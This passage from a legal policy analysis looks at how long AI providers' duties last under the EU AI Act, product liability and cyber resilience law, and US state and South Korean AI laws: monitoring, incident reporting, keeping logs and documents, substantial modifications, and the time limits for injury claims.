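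The Act does not define "lifetime". It could mean the period for which the provider expects the system to work, as in device law, or the whole time that anyone uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of post-market monitoring, which refers to "experience gained from the use of AI systems". This fits the longer reading better, since people can keep gaining experience from using a system after its expected life ends.

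The European Commission could clear this up in its guidance on monitoring plans, which is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start. The Commission was originally going to issue a binding template for these plans, but the July amendments replaced it with a voluntary one so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. Makers of medical devices can build the AI Act's monitoring into their existing device plans if the protection is equivalent. Many will probably do so, and they might then carry over the shorter device period unless the Commission advises otherwise in its guidance.

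Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Article 73*, in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, gives a normal deadline of 15 days, shortened to 10 days after a death and 2 days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. For medical devices, the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights law, because device law already covers injuries.

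These deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so a provider could miss a deadline before it knows about the incident. Suppose an employer discovers that its hiring software has been rejecting women unlawfully and waits three weeks to tell the provider. If the 15 days started when the employer found out, the deadline has already passed. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, but the provider depends on them to do it.

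The Act sets no date after which a provider can stop reporting. A provider investigating an incident must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This matters most for hosted models, which a provider can change for all users within hours. Keeping an exact copy of the faulty version would let the provider repair the fault quickly and still preserve the evidence.

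Sources give different start dates for incident reporting under Article 73. The Future of Life Institute gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Article 73 covers no systems until those rules apply, so in practice reporting starts on the central bank's dates. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reports by August 2025, but the central bank still lists it as a draft.

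### Documents, logs and certificates

A provider must keep its technical documentation, quality-management documents and declaration of conformity for ten years after it places the system on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*. The EU AI Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a system, which suggests that the ten years start with the first copy. EU medical device law counts the ten years from the last device placed on the market. Suppose a company sells the same hiring tool from January 2028 to January 2036. On that reading of the AI Act, it could destroy the documents in January 2038, when its last customer has had the tool for two years. If the device rule applied, it would have to keep them until January 2046.

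The ten-year rule covers the monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. It does not mention the data the provider collects under the plan. A provider could apparently keep its plan for detecting drift and delete the results, although the results would be more useful to an investigator.

Logs are the automatic records a system makes while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events over their whole lifetime, but the minimum time for keeping those records is much shorter. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period, and financial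 institutions keep their logs under financial services rules.

Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. Most of the logs from a hosted hiring tool may be on the provider's servers, while the employer may have the only copy of those from a downloaded tool. An employer that wrongly assumes its provider keeps the logs may not find out until an applicant complains. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question.

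Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses, and providers can renew them after a reassessment. This is the only part of the Act that requires reassessment after a fixed number of years. Among the listed uses, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition. Providers of hiring tools, for example, assess their own products and have no certificate to renew.

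Some of these periods could still change for AI in products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that the AI Act's duties can be limited there. The duties it can limit include keeping documents for ten years and, for providers, keeping logs for six months, but not lifetime monitoring or incident reporting.

### Systems released before the start date

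Article 111 of the EU AI Act exempts systems released before the high-risk duties take effect, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so the Act does not require an employer with an exempt hiring tool to keep logs for six months. The bans on certain practices, such as some forms of manipulation, apply to both old and new systems.

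The exemption also covers copies that the company has not yet sold. According to the European Parliament and Council, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. Later units of the same design can be sold without new obligations or certification. Suppose the company in the earlier example also sells its X-ray tool in the EU from January 2028, seven months before the duties for products start, until December 2031. Every copy would be exempt, including the last, as long as the design stayed the same. Device law would still require monitoring, but the company would owe none of the AI Act's additional duties.

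Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. The Act doesn't define "public authority", so it is unclear whether this deadline would apply to a tool sold to public hospitals.

Critics object that private companies can use old systems indefinitely without complying. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of hiring software. If a company releases it before 2 December 2027, "it may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". The article also suggests the delay could encourage companies to release products early. A single lawful sale in November 2027 would exempt thousands of identical copies sold later.

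Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high-level overviews* points out that product safety law usually handles old products differently, giving companies extra time and then setting a date after which they can no longer sell products that do not comply. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's data protection authorities objected in 2021 to exempting existing systems and repeated the objection when lawmakers were considering the delay.

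Defenders of the exemption reply that companies need to know which rules apply to what they have already built and bought. The Act's explanation, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, refers to legal certainty, time to adapt, and "continuity of the use of AI systems". A small employer that bought a hiring tool in 2026 cannot produce the training records and test results the Act requires. If the provider refused to produce them or no longer existed, the employer would have to abandon a tool that was lawful when purchased. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still apply to exempt systems.

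This is a good argument for a long transition but a weak one for a transition with no end, because a deadline announced years in advance also gives legal certainty. Lawmakers set such a deadline for public authorities. They also set one for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which must comply by 2 August 2027 if they were released before August 2025.

The exemption may not last long for hosted systems, because their providers often change them, but it could last much longer for software that runs unchanged on a customer's computers. The rule also gives providers a reason to avoid improvements, since a significant design change would trigger every high-risk duty at once. Drift does not end the exemption, so a hiring tool that became steadily less accurate would stay exempt as long as its design stayed the same.

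### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these have applied to new models since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act does not specify a number of days.

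The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, specifies many of the periods that the Act leaves open. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. They give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and why they consider those risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe this justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a jump in the model's abilities.

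The company must also make an update at least every six months, but only for models among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. These regular updates therefore end once the model is no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use it.

This concentrates effort on the models most likely to have dangerous new abilities. But an older model can also gain abilities when someone builds a better scaffold around it, as Qian and colleagues showed with GPT-5.4-mini. The company would then have to update its report only if it learned of the improvement and judged that the change undermined the earlier assessment. Retesting older models every year with current scaffolds would make the company more likely to learn of such improvements, and would take much less effort than a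 full report every six months.

Record-keeping under the Code lasts longer. A signatory keeps earlier versions of its model documentation until ten years after the model's release. It keeps records of a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or the record, whichever is later. If an incident occurred in the ninth year after release, the signatory would therefore keep the records until at least the fourteenth.

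The duty to protect a model's weights from theft lasts until the company securely deletes the weights or publishes them for download. A company that retires a model but keeps its weights in storage still has to guard them. Once anyone can download the model, theft no longer matters, but the other risks may be greater because the company can no longer withdraw it.

### California, New York and South Korea

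California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any significant change within 30 days. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

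SB 53 does not require a company to monitor each model for a set time. Under its main record-keeping rule, a developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes but must keep the full text for five years.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep their full safety protocols and test records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The final version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, appears to require developers to keep the full text of redacted documents for five years, as California does, regardless of how long they deploy the model. It gives them 72 hours to report incidents, which is less time than California allows.

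The change makes a large difference for models that stay in use. Suppose a developer releases a model and publishes its safety documents in January 2027, then withdraws the model in January 2034. Under New York's original rule, the developer would have had to keep the full documents until January 2039. If the requirement instead lasts a flat five years from publication, it can delete them in January 2032, while customers are still using the model.

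The flat period is simpler to administer, especially for an open-weight model, where it can be hard to tell when deployment ended. But a safety protocol takes little storage and contains little personal data, so a developer would gain almost nothing by deleting it while the model is in use.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its rules for high-impact AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems, require companies to keep documents on their safety measures for five years.

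| Law | Duty | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Monitor a high-risk system | The system's lifetime, which the Act does not define |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents | No end date; each report is due within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act | Keep technical documents | Ten years from release |
| EU AI Act | Keep logs | At least six months |
| EU AI Act | Renew certificates, where required | Every four or five years at most |
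| EU Code of Practice | Update risk reports regularly | Every six months while the model is among the company's most capable |
| EU Code of Practice | Keep model documentation | Ten years from release |
| EU Code of Practice | Keep incident records | At least five years from the incident or the record, whichever is later |
| California SB 53 | Keep the full text of redacted documents | Five years |
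| New York RAISE Act | Keep the full text of redacted documents | Apparently five years; originally deployment plus five years |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Keep documents on safety measures | Five years |

### When the logs disappear before the claim

Six months is much shorter than the time injured people have to bring a claim. Suppose a company first sells an X-ray tool in the EU in September 2028, after the high-risk duties have started. In March 2031 the tool misses a tumour, and the patient finds out in March 2033. With a limitation period of three years from discovery, the patient can sue until March 2036. The company and the hospital could have deleted the logs in September 2031, eighteen months before the patient found out.

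The technical documents would survive until September 2038. A court could see how the company had tested the tool, but perhaps not what score it gave this patient or which cut-off the hospital was using. Without those details, it would be hard to tell whether the tool missed the tumour or the radiologist overruled a correct warning.

A regulator could have the same problem. The AI Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. It can impose fines up to five years after an infringement, or after a continuing infringement ends, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It can also order a company to retain data and documents, but the order cannot bring back logs that the company has already deleted.

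The Act sets a minimum of six months and requires the period to suit the system's purpose. A cancer-screening tool, whose mistakes take years to appear, arguably needs its records kept much longer than a tool that sorts job applications. But the Act gives no examples or formula for setting the period, and a company that wants to save money or limit the evidence against it has a reason to choose the minimum.

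Keeping logs longer reduces privacy and gives thieves more data to steal. Logs can contain medical details, job applications or intimate conversations, and almost all of them concern people who will never make a claim. EU data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Under the AI Act, companies that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check a system for bias must delete that data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects the people in the data, but it can also remove evidence that the system discriminated in the past.

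The cost of storage is a weaker objection. If each log entry is two kilobytes, a clinic network that reads 10,000 X-rays a year produces 20 megabytes of logs annually, and ten years of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. A chatbot with a million uses a day, at ten kilobytes each, produces about 3.7 terabytes a year, which is modest for a company of that size. The larger costs would probably be keeping the data secure, answering people's requests to see or delete it, and keeping the files readable until 2036.

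For tools such as the X-ray program, a hospital should be able to keep most of the useful evidence without keeping everything. It could store a short entry for each image, with the date, software version, cut-off and score, under a code instead of the patient's name. It could keep these entries until the time for claims has passed and delete the more detailed logs after six months, unless someone had complained. If the provider also kept a working copy of each version, an expert could run the patient's original X-ray through it again, and a fixed algorithm should return the same score as it did in 2031.

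This doesn't work as well for chatbots and AI agents. Their answers are partly random and can depend on the user's earlier conversations or on web pages that have since changed, so rerunning the model may produce a different answer. The full conversation may be the only evidence of what the system did, but it is the most private part of the log. One option is to let users keep their own copy and require the company to preserve its copy when a user complains or an incident comes to light, though people who don't learn of the harm within six months won't complain in time.

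## When does an update restart the clock?

An update restarts a legal period only if it is a substantial modification, a change large enough for the law to treat the altered product as a new one. Most updates are too minor to count. Under EU product liability law, a substantial modification starts a new ten-year expiry period for claims. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company has to reconsider its support period but may be able to keep the old end date. Under the AI Act, the provider has to reassess a high-risk system unless it planned and assessed the change in advance.

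### What counts as substantial?

The idea that an altered product can count as new comes from EU rules for physical goods. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the regulation think tank CERRE, traces it to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product law. Under the Blue Guide, an altered product is new if it meets three conditions: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is different or the risk is higher; and someone then supplies the product or puts it into use. Newer laws combine these conditions differently.

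| Law | When a change is substantial | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The product's own safety rules class it as substantial. If they set no test, it must be an unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type that also alters the hazard or raises the risk | A new expiry period |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose | The company reassesses the product and its support period |
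| EU AI Act | It was not planned in the first assessment, and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | A new conformity assessment |
| US device law | It could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or it is a major change in intended use | A new application to the FDA, unless an approved plan covers the change |

The size of an update matters less than whether the original risk assessment covered its effects. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* (March 2026) gives the example of an app that adds a "remember me" button. The change is small, but the app now stores login tokens that a thief could steal, so the change is substantial if the original risk assessment did not cover this. In another example, a messaging app adds group chats, which is a much bigger change for users but is not substantial because the company had assessed the risks before the first release.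 The final guidance keeps the "remember me" example, according to Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act new implementation guidance* (2026).

The Product Liability Directive takes its test for a substantial modification from other laws. On a literal reading, if adding a login button counts as a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, it could also give people ten more years to claim for injuries unrelated to logging in.

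### A worked example

Suppose that in January 2027 a company releases a program that warns gas suppliers of dangerous pressure in their pipes. Several suppliers install it that month. The company issues a minor update every month until January 2030, when it adds the ability to open and close valves. The company had not foreseen this change in its risk assessment. The Commission's draft treats a very similar change, from displaying data about machines to controlling them, as substantial.

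The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software released after 9 December 2026, whether customers download it or use it online. An injured person must normally start a claim within ten years of the product's release or of its last substantial modification. The limit is 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

| Version that caused the harm | Expiry period starts | Normal expiry | Expiry for slow-developing injuries |
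|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with or without the minor updates | January 2027 | January 2037 | January 2052 |
| Modified | January 2030 | January 2040 | January 2055 |

The 35 minor updates between February 2027 and December 2029 do not move the first date. The company is still liable if one of them introduces a fault, but people have less time to claim. If the November 2029 update is faulty, claims for harm caused by that version end seven years and two months later. If the company keeps issuing minor updates and introduces a fault in November 2038, claims end only fourteen months later.

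A supplier that never installs the valve controls still runs the original version. If the program's faulty warnings injure people in two towns in 2038, people in one town may be able to claim while people in the other are a year too late, because their suppliers used different versions. An injured person would need logs showing which version was running, and those may be gone by then.

The modification would also bring the program under two other laws. It went on sale before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act began in December 2027, so until 2030 the company had to report only attacks and serious security incidents. According to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), only the modified part of such an older product has to comply. Star adds an exception for changes that undermine the security of the whole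 product, which valve controls might do.

A program that protects the gas supply would probably also be high-risk under the AI Act. It was exempt from the Act's duties because of its release date, but a significant design change ends the exemption. The company would have to assess the modified program and start monitoring it for its lifetime.

### Does the support period start again?

Summaries of the Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act seem to disagree about how a substantial modification affects the support period. Orrick reports that a company must reassess the period after such a modification but does not automatically have to reset or extend it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* gives the same account. But the security firm SCHUTZWERK advises in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) that each substantially modified version needs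 its own support period.

Both can be right if the new version needs its own end date but that date can be the same as before. Suppose a company supports a dictation program until January 2033 and substantially modifies it in 2031. If people are likely to stop using it by January 2033, the company could keep that date. If the new features will keep people using it until 2037, support should last until then. The usual rules on expected use and the five-year minimum still apply.

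### Changes approved in advance

The United States has a formal way to avoid some restarts. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan for an AI device have three parts:

- **The changes.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, and whether it will apply to every copy or differ between hospitals.
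- **The method.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores the new version must reach.
- **The effects.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the method controls the risks.

The maker of a chest X-ray tool might plan to retrain it for two new brands of scanner. The plan could require the new version to catch at least 90% of tumours in 1,000 fresh images from each new scanner without getting worse on the old scanners. The company could then release the new version without a new application only if it met those requirements. It could not use the plan to turn the tumour detector into a tool for finding broken ribs, because that is a different intended use.

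Most AI devices that the FDA has cleared have no such plan, and many of them reached the market before the option existed. A plan helps only with changes that a company can describe years ahead, so it suits regular retraining better than replacing a language model with one that does not exist yet.

The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before approving the device, whereas under the AI Act some providers, such as those of hiring tools, assess themselves.

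As CERRE points out, providers can choose how broadly to define that first assessment, and a broad one could spare them later reassessments. Because the Product Liability Directive uses the AI Act's test, a broad assessment could also prevent a new expiry period from starting, leaving injured people less time to claim. A plan should therefore do more than permit "improvements in accuracy". Like the X-ray plan, it should include a test that an update can fail.

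### Many small updates

Suppose each of the 35 minor updates to the gas program lowers the share of dangerous events it catches by 0.2 percentage points. No single update makes a noticeable difference, but by December 2029 the share has fallen from 95% to 88%, and the program misses more than twice as many events as it did at release.

EU law is unclear on whether these updates together count as a substantial modification. The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive refer to the initial assessment, which suggests comparing the program with the 2027 version, but both definitions describe a single change. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to keep their risk assessments up to date, and a company might treat each revised assessment as the new starting point. SCHUTZWERK recommends a security review before every release. That would catch a new connection to the internet, but it could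 miss a slow decline if each review compared the program only with the previous month's version. FDA guidance from 2017 avoids this problem by telling manufacturers to compare a device with the last version the agency cleared and consider the total effect of all changes since then.

Even with the right comparison, somebody has to decide when the modification happened. If a fall of three percentage points is substantial, the program crosses that threshold with its fifteenth update, in April 2028, and claims expire in April 2038. If the threshold is five points, the program crosses it with the twenty-fifth update, in February 2029, and claims expire in February 2039.

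Continuous learning makes the date even harder to find. Under the Directive's recitals, an AI system can substantially modify itself by learning, and the new expiry period starts when the modification "is actually made". A system that learns a little every day may have no single day when that happens. The company could save a copy each month and run the same tests on all of them, which would at least narrow the date to a particular month.

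### When someone else makes the change

A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk AI system becomes its provider under the AI Act. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos. The retailer would probably become the provider and take over the duties to assess the tool, monitor it and keep its documents.

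The answer is less clear if the department only lowers the shortlist cut-off on a settings page the vendor supplied. The code is unchanged, but the tool may now select different people, just as a new cut-off changed which patients the tuberculosis software flagged in Ho Chi Minh City. Vendors could prevent many disputes by testing a range of settings before release and stating that range in the instructions. Changes within the range would then be planned, and customers would know the risk of going outside it.

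Under the same Act, a deployer can become a provider by using a general-purpose system for a high-risk task. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff an AI assistant, which the personnel department then uses to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary employers into providers. Its research series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the threshold is set, but the concern is reasonable because few employers have the records a provider must keep. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it was still preparing in June 2026.

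Product liability law gives more protection to those who modify a product. They are liable as manufacturers only if they act outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply the product or put it into service. They can also escape liability by proving that the fault lies in a part they did not affect. This defence works well for a firm that replaces one component of a machine, but much less well for one that fine-tunes a language model, because training on one subject can change the model's answers on others.

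The defence could also leave an injured person with nobody to claim against. For example, an outside firm might add the valve controls in January 2030 without the original company's consent. If someone is then hurt in 2038 because of a fault in the pressure warnings that dates from 2027, the outside firm can show that it did not change the warnings, and the original company can argue that its ten years ended in January 2037. The Directive does not expressly settle whether the new expiry period also applies to the original company, so the courts may have to decide.

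"Control" is hard to define for AI. It includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises, so a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers may remain liable for the results. Developers of open-weight models often permit modification in their licences. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another product merely by making it technically possible, but a licence that expressly allows changes does more than make them possible.

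### When behaviour changes but the model does not

Updating one AI system can disrupt another that hasn't changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that rating to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on more recent patients, under a plan declared in advance. The ratings become more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was tested with the old ratings and may now miss patients whose condition is worsening.

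Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, because the first provider planned its change and nobody changed the second system. No period restarts, even though the alarms may have become less safe on a known date. Drift doesn't restart a period either, because the definitions require a change to the product itself, not to the patients or data around it. By contrast, CERRE counts new instructions, tools or filters among the changes that could affect a system's compliance, even if the model's weights stay the same.

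A regulator could deal with these cases by restarting the period whenever a system's measured behaviour changes by more than a set amount, whatever the cause. CERRE suggests supplementing general criteria with performance thresholds to make decisions more predictable. Such thresholds could catch small updates that add up, as well as failures caused by other systems.

Real changes in a system's performance are hard to tell from chance variation. Suppose a system catches 90% of tumours, and a hospital tests it every month on 400 new X-rays with confirmed tumours. The clock restarts if the result differs from 90% by at least three percentage points. Even if the system never changes, the chance of a false restart is about 5.5% each month, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 49%. With 4,000 X-rays a month, false restarts would almost never happen, but few hospitals see that many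 confirmed tumours.

Testing the system on the same 400 X-rays every month would remove most of this random variation. It would reveal a change to the model but not a change in the patients. A regulator would need both kinds of test, with separate results for groups such as older patients, because a gain for one group can offset a decline for another and leave the average unchanged.

A change in measured behaviour is therefore a better reason to run new tests and monitor more closely than to start a new expiry period. A false alarm that triggers monitoring creates some extra work, but one that restarts liability could expose a company to years of additional claims, and the two sides would have good reason to argue over which month's test counted. Measured behaviour can also change because a hospital's patients have changed, and it would be hard to justify renewing a company's liability for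 that reason.

### Does a restart punish companies for fixing faults?

Companies may put off repairs if each one brings new obligations. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, raised this concern when the Commission consulted on its draft guidance, fearing that every bug fix could start another five years of support. The final guidance confirms that minor updates do not automatically start a new support period.

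Security fixes are usually exempt too. Under the recitals to the Cyber Resilience Act, an update designed to reduce security risk is not substantial if the product's purpose stays the same, even if the update limits some functions. The Commission's draft gives a few exceptions. In one, a program encrypts files on the user's computer, and the company repairs it by having it send all the files to the company's servers instead. Users now have a different kind of product with new risks, so it makes sense to assess it again.

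Product liability law gives companies a reason to repair faults quickly, because for most repairs withholding the fix carries more legal risk than releasing it. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates can be liable for failing to supply one that is necessary for safety, and releasing an update does not by itself prove that the older version was defective.

The objection is stronger for major improvements to old products, because a restart extends the expiry period by however long it has already run. Adding valve controls in January 2030 extends the gas company's liability by three years, but adding them in December 2036 would extend it by almost ten. A company might therefore prefer to leave an ageing product alone. But a major change can introduce new faults however old the product is, and people harmed by them need time to claim.

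The AI Act may discourage some useful repairs because its definition of "substantial modification" has no exception for changes that make a system safer. Retraining a hiring tool to treat women more fairly could affect its compliance with the accuracy requirements and call for a new assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. But it is hard to show that retraining has left part of a model unaffected, so the provider may have to repeat most of the tests. It could avoid this by planning for likely repairs before release, though that would not help with a fault nobody foresaw.

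## How long should injured people be able to claim?

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The EU first adopted the ten-year limit in 1985, when a manufacturer could do little about a product once it had left the factory. The provider of an AI system can often change it for as long as people use it, which weakens some of the reasons for such a limit.

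### Who can claim, and until when?

The Directive covers products released on or after 9 December 2026. Its original text said "after 9 December 2026", which would have left products released on that day under neither the new law nor the old one. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected this. Older products stay under the 1985 Directive, which has the same three-year and ten-year periods but no exception for injuries that are slow to appear.

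People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. They have to show that the product was less safe than the public may expect or the law requires, and that this caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. They cannot claim for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses alone. If hiring software wrongly rejected an applicant, the applicant would have to claim under another law, with its own time limits.

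The three years start once the injured person knows, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the identity of a company that is liable for it. With AI, people can learn these facts years apart. A patient may learn of a missed tumour in 2033 without knowing that software read the X-ray, and hear of the fault only when the company recalls the tool in 2035.

Suppose a company first sells the chest X-ray tool in the EU in September 2028 and never substantially modifies it, and each patient learns all three facts on the same day.

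| Tool misses the tumour | Patient learns of it | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|
| March 2031 | March 2033 | March 2036 |
| March 2037 | March 2038 | September 2038 |
| March 2037 | March 2039 | March 2042 if the injury counts as slow to appear; otherwise already too late |
| November 2038 | Any date | No claim under the Directive |

The patient who finds out in March 2038 has six months to claim instead of three years, because the ten years run out first. The patient who finds out a year later can claim only under the 25-year exception. According to the recitals of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the exception is for injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge "according to medical evidence". That seems to fit a small tumour that grows unnoticed. But Tulibacka (2025) points out in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future* that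 the Directive does not define such injuries and leaves the question to national law.

The exception helps only people who were hurt early and found out late, so it would not help the patient whose X-ray the tool misread in November 2038. Such late injuries may be quite common, because drift can make a tool more dangerous in its eleventh year than in its first.

### Faults that arise after release

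A kettle manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the kettle went on the market. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a connected online service or a missing safety update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises the change, or if it can supply updates. A company that could send hospitals an update therefore still controls its X-ray tool, even if it hasn't updated it for years.

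Suppose a hospital buys a new brand of scanner in 2032, and the tool starts to miss tumours on the new images. The company cannot defend itself by showing that the tool worked well on the scanners of 2028. If retraining would have fixed the problem, an injured patient can argue that the defect was the lack of a necessary update. The recitals discuss missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, but the Directive itself refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which is broad enough to include drift. Courts have not yet decided whether it does.

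The recitals also state that the Directive creates no obligation to provide updates, although a company can still be liable for harm caused by missing ones. A regulator could enforce a duty to update before anyone was hurt. Liability only makes the company pay afterwards, so the company may decide that a few claims would cost less than maintaining an old product. Prighter's *Recital 31*, a copy of part of the Cyber Resilience Act, explains that lawmakers put the duty to supply security updates in that Act and left compensation to the Directive.

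A company's obligations under the two laws can end on different dates for the same product. Suppose a company sells a smart oven in January 2028 and supports it until January 2035. In 2036 an attacker uses a known flaw to switch the oven on, and the kitchen burns down. The company no longer has a duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to supply a fix. But if it could still have supplied one, the family may be able to claim until January 2038, and the attacker's part in the fire does not reduce what the company owes.

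A company is not liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. The hospital owns the X-ray tool, so a patient could lose the claim against the company because of the hospital's mistake and would have to sue the hospital under national law. Courts consider a product's safety at the moment it left the manufacturer's control, so a company could also gain by deliberately ending its control early, by shutting down its update system.

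Control also limits the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Whatever the company itself knew, it has to show that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect at any time while it controlled the product. If researchers develop a test in 2034 that exposes a fault in the X-ray tool, the company can no longer rely on the science of 2028. AI models that can find decades-old flaws make this defence even harder to use. Member states may also abolish it for some products.

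However, a provider's continued control over a system does not extend the ten-year limit. If a provider hosted an unmodified X-ray tool for 20 years, patients hurt in the second decade would have no claim under the Directive, even though the provider could have repaired or withdrawn the tool at any time.

### *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*

In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether the ten-year cut-off violates the rights of people whose illness develops gradually. The case was about a vaccine and the 1985 Directive, but the new Directive keeps the same basic time limits.

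LF, a French employee, received Sanofi Pasteur's vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and polio on 20 March 2003, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for Vaccines* (2025). She developed persistent ailments in 2004. After a muscle biopsy in 2008, doctors diagnosed macrophagic myofasciitis, a muscle condition, and attributed it to aluminium hydroxide, an ingredient that strengthens the body's response to the vaccine.

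In 2015 LF applied to the French compensation body for medical accidents, according to William Fry's *Sanofi Pasteur SA*. An expert concluded in September 2016 that her condition had stabilised and that there was too little evidence to link it to the vaccine. The body rejected her claim, and she sued Sanofi in June 2020.

*EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) traces the case through the French courts. A judge dismissed the claim as too late, and in May 2022 the Court of Appeal in Caen largely agreed. In July 2023 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that decision, reasoning that the three-year period cannot start until a progressive illness stabilises. It sent the case to the Court of Appeal in Rouen, which asked the Court of Justice whether this was right and whether the ten-year cut-off was valid.

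On 19 June 2025 Advocate General Laila Medina gave the Court an independent, non-binding opinion that the cut-off was invalid for people with a progressive disease who could not fully assess their injury within ten years. She relied on the right to a court in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission, the Council and the Dutch government had argued that the Charter did not apply, because after ten years LF had no right left to protect. Medina replied that a court must still be able to review the cut-off itself, including its length and starting date.

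Her main concern was that people would have to sue before they knew how ill they would become. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-388/24 / Opinion* (2025), she warned that an early claim could bring too little compensation or fail for lack of evidence. She did not think national negligence laws solved the problem, because people who use them lose the Directive's easier rules of proof. She therefore proposed starting the three years only when the illness stabilises.

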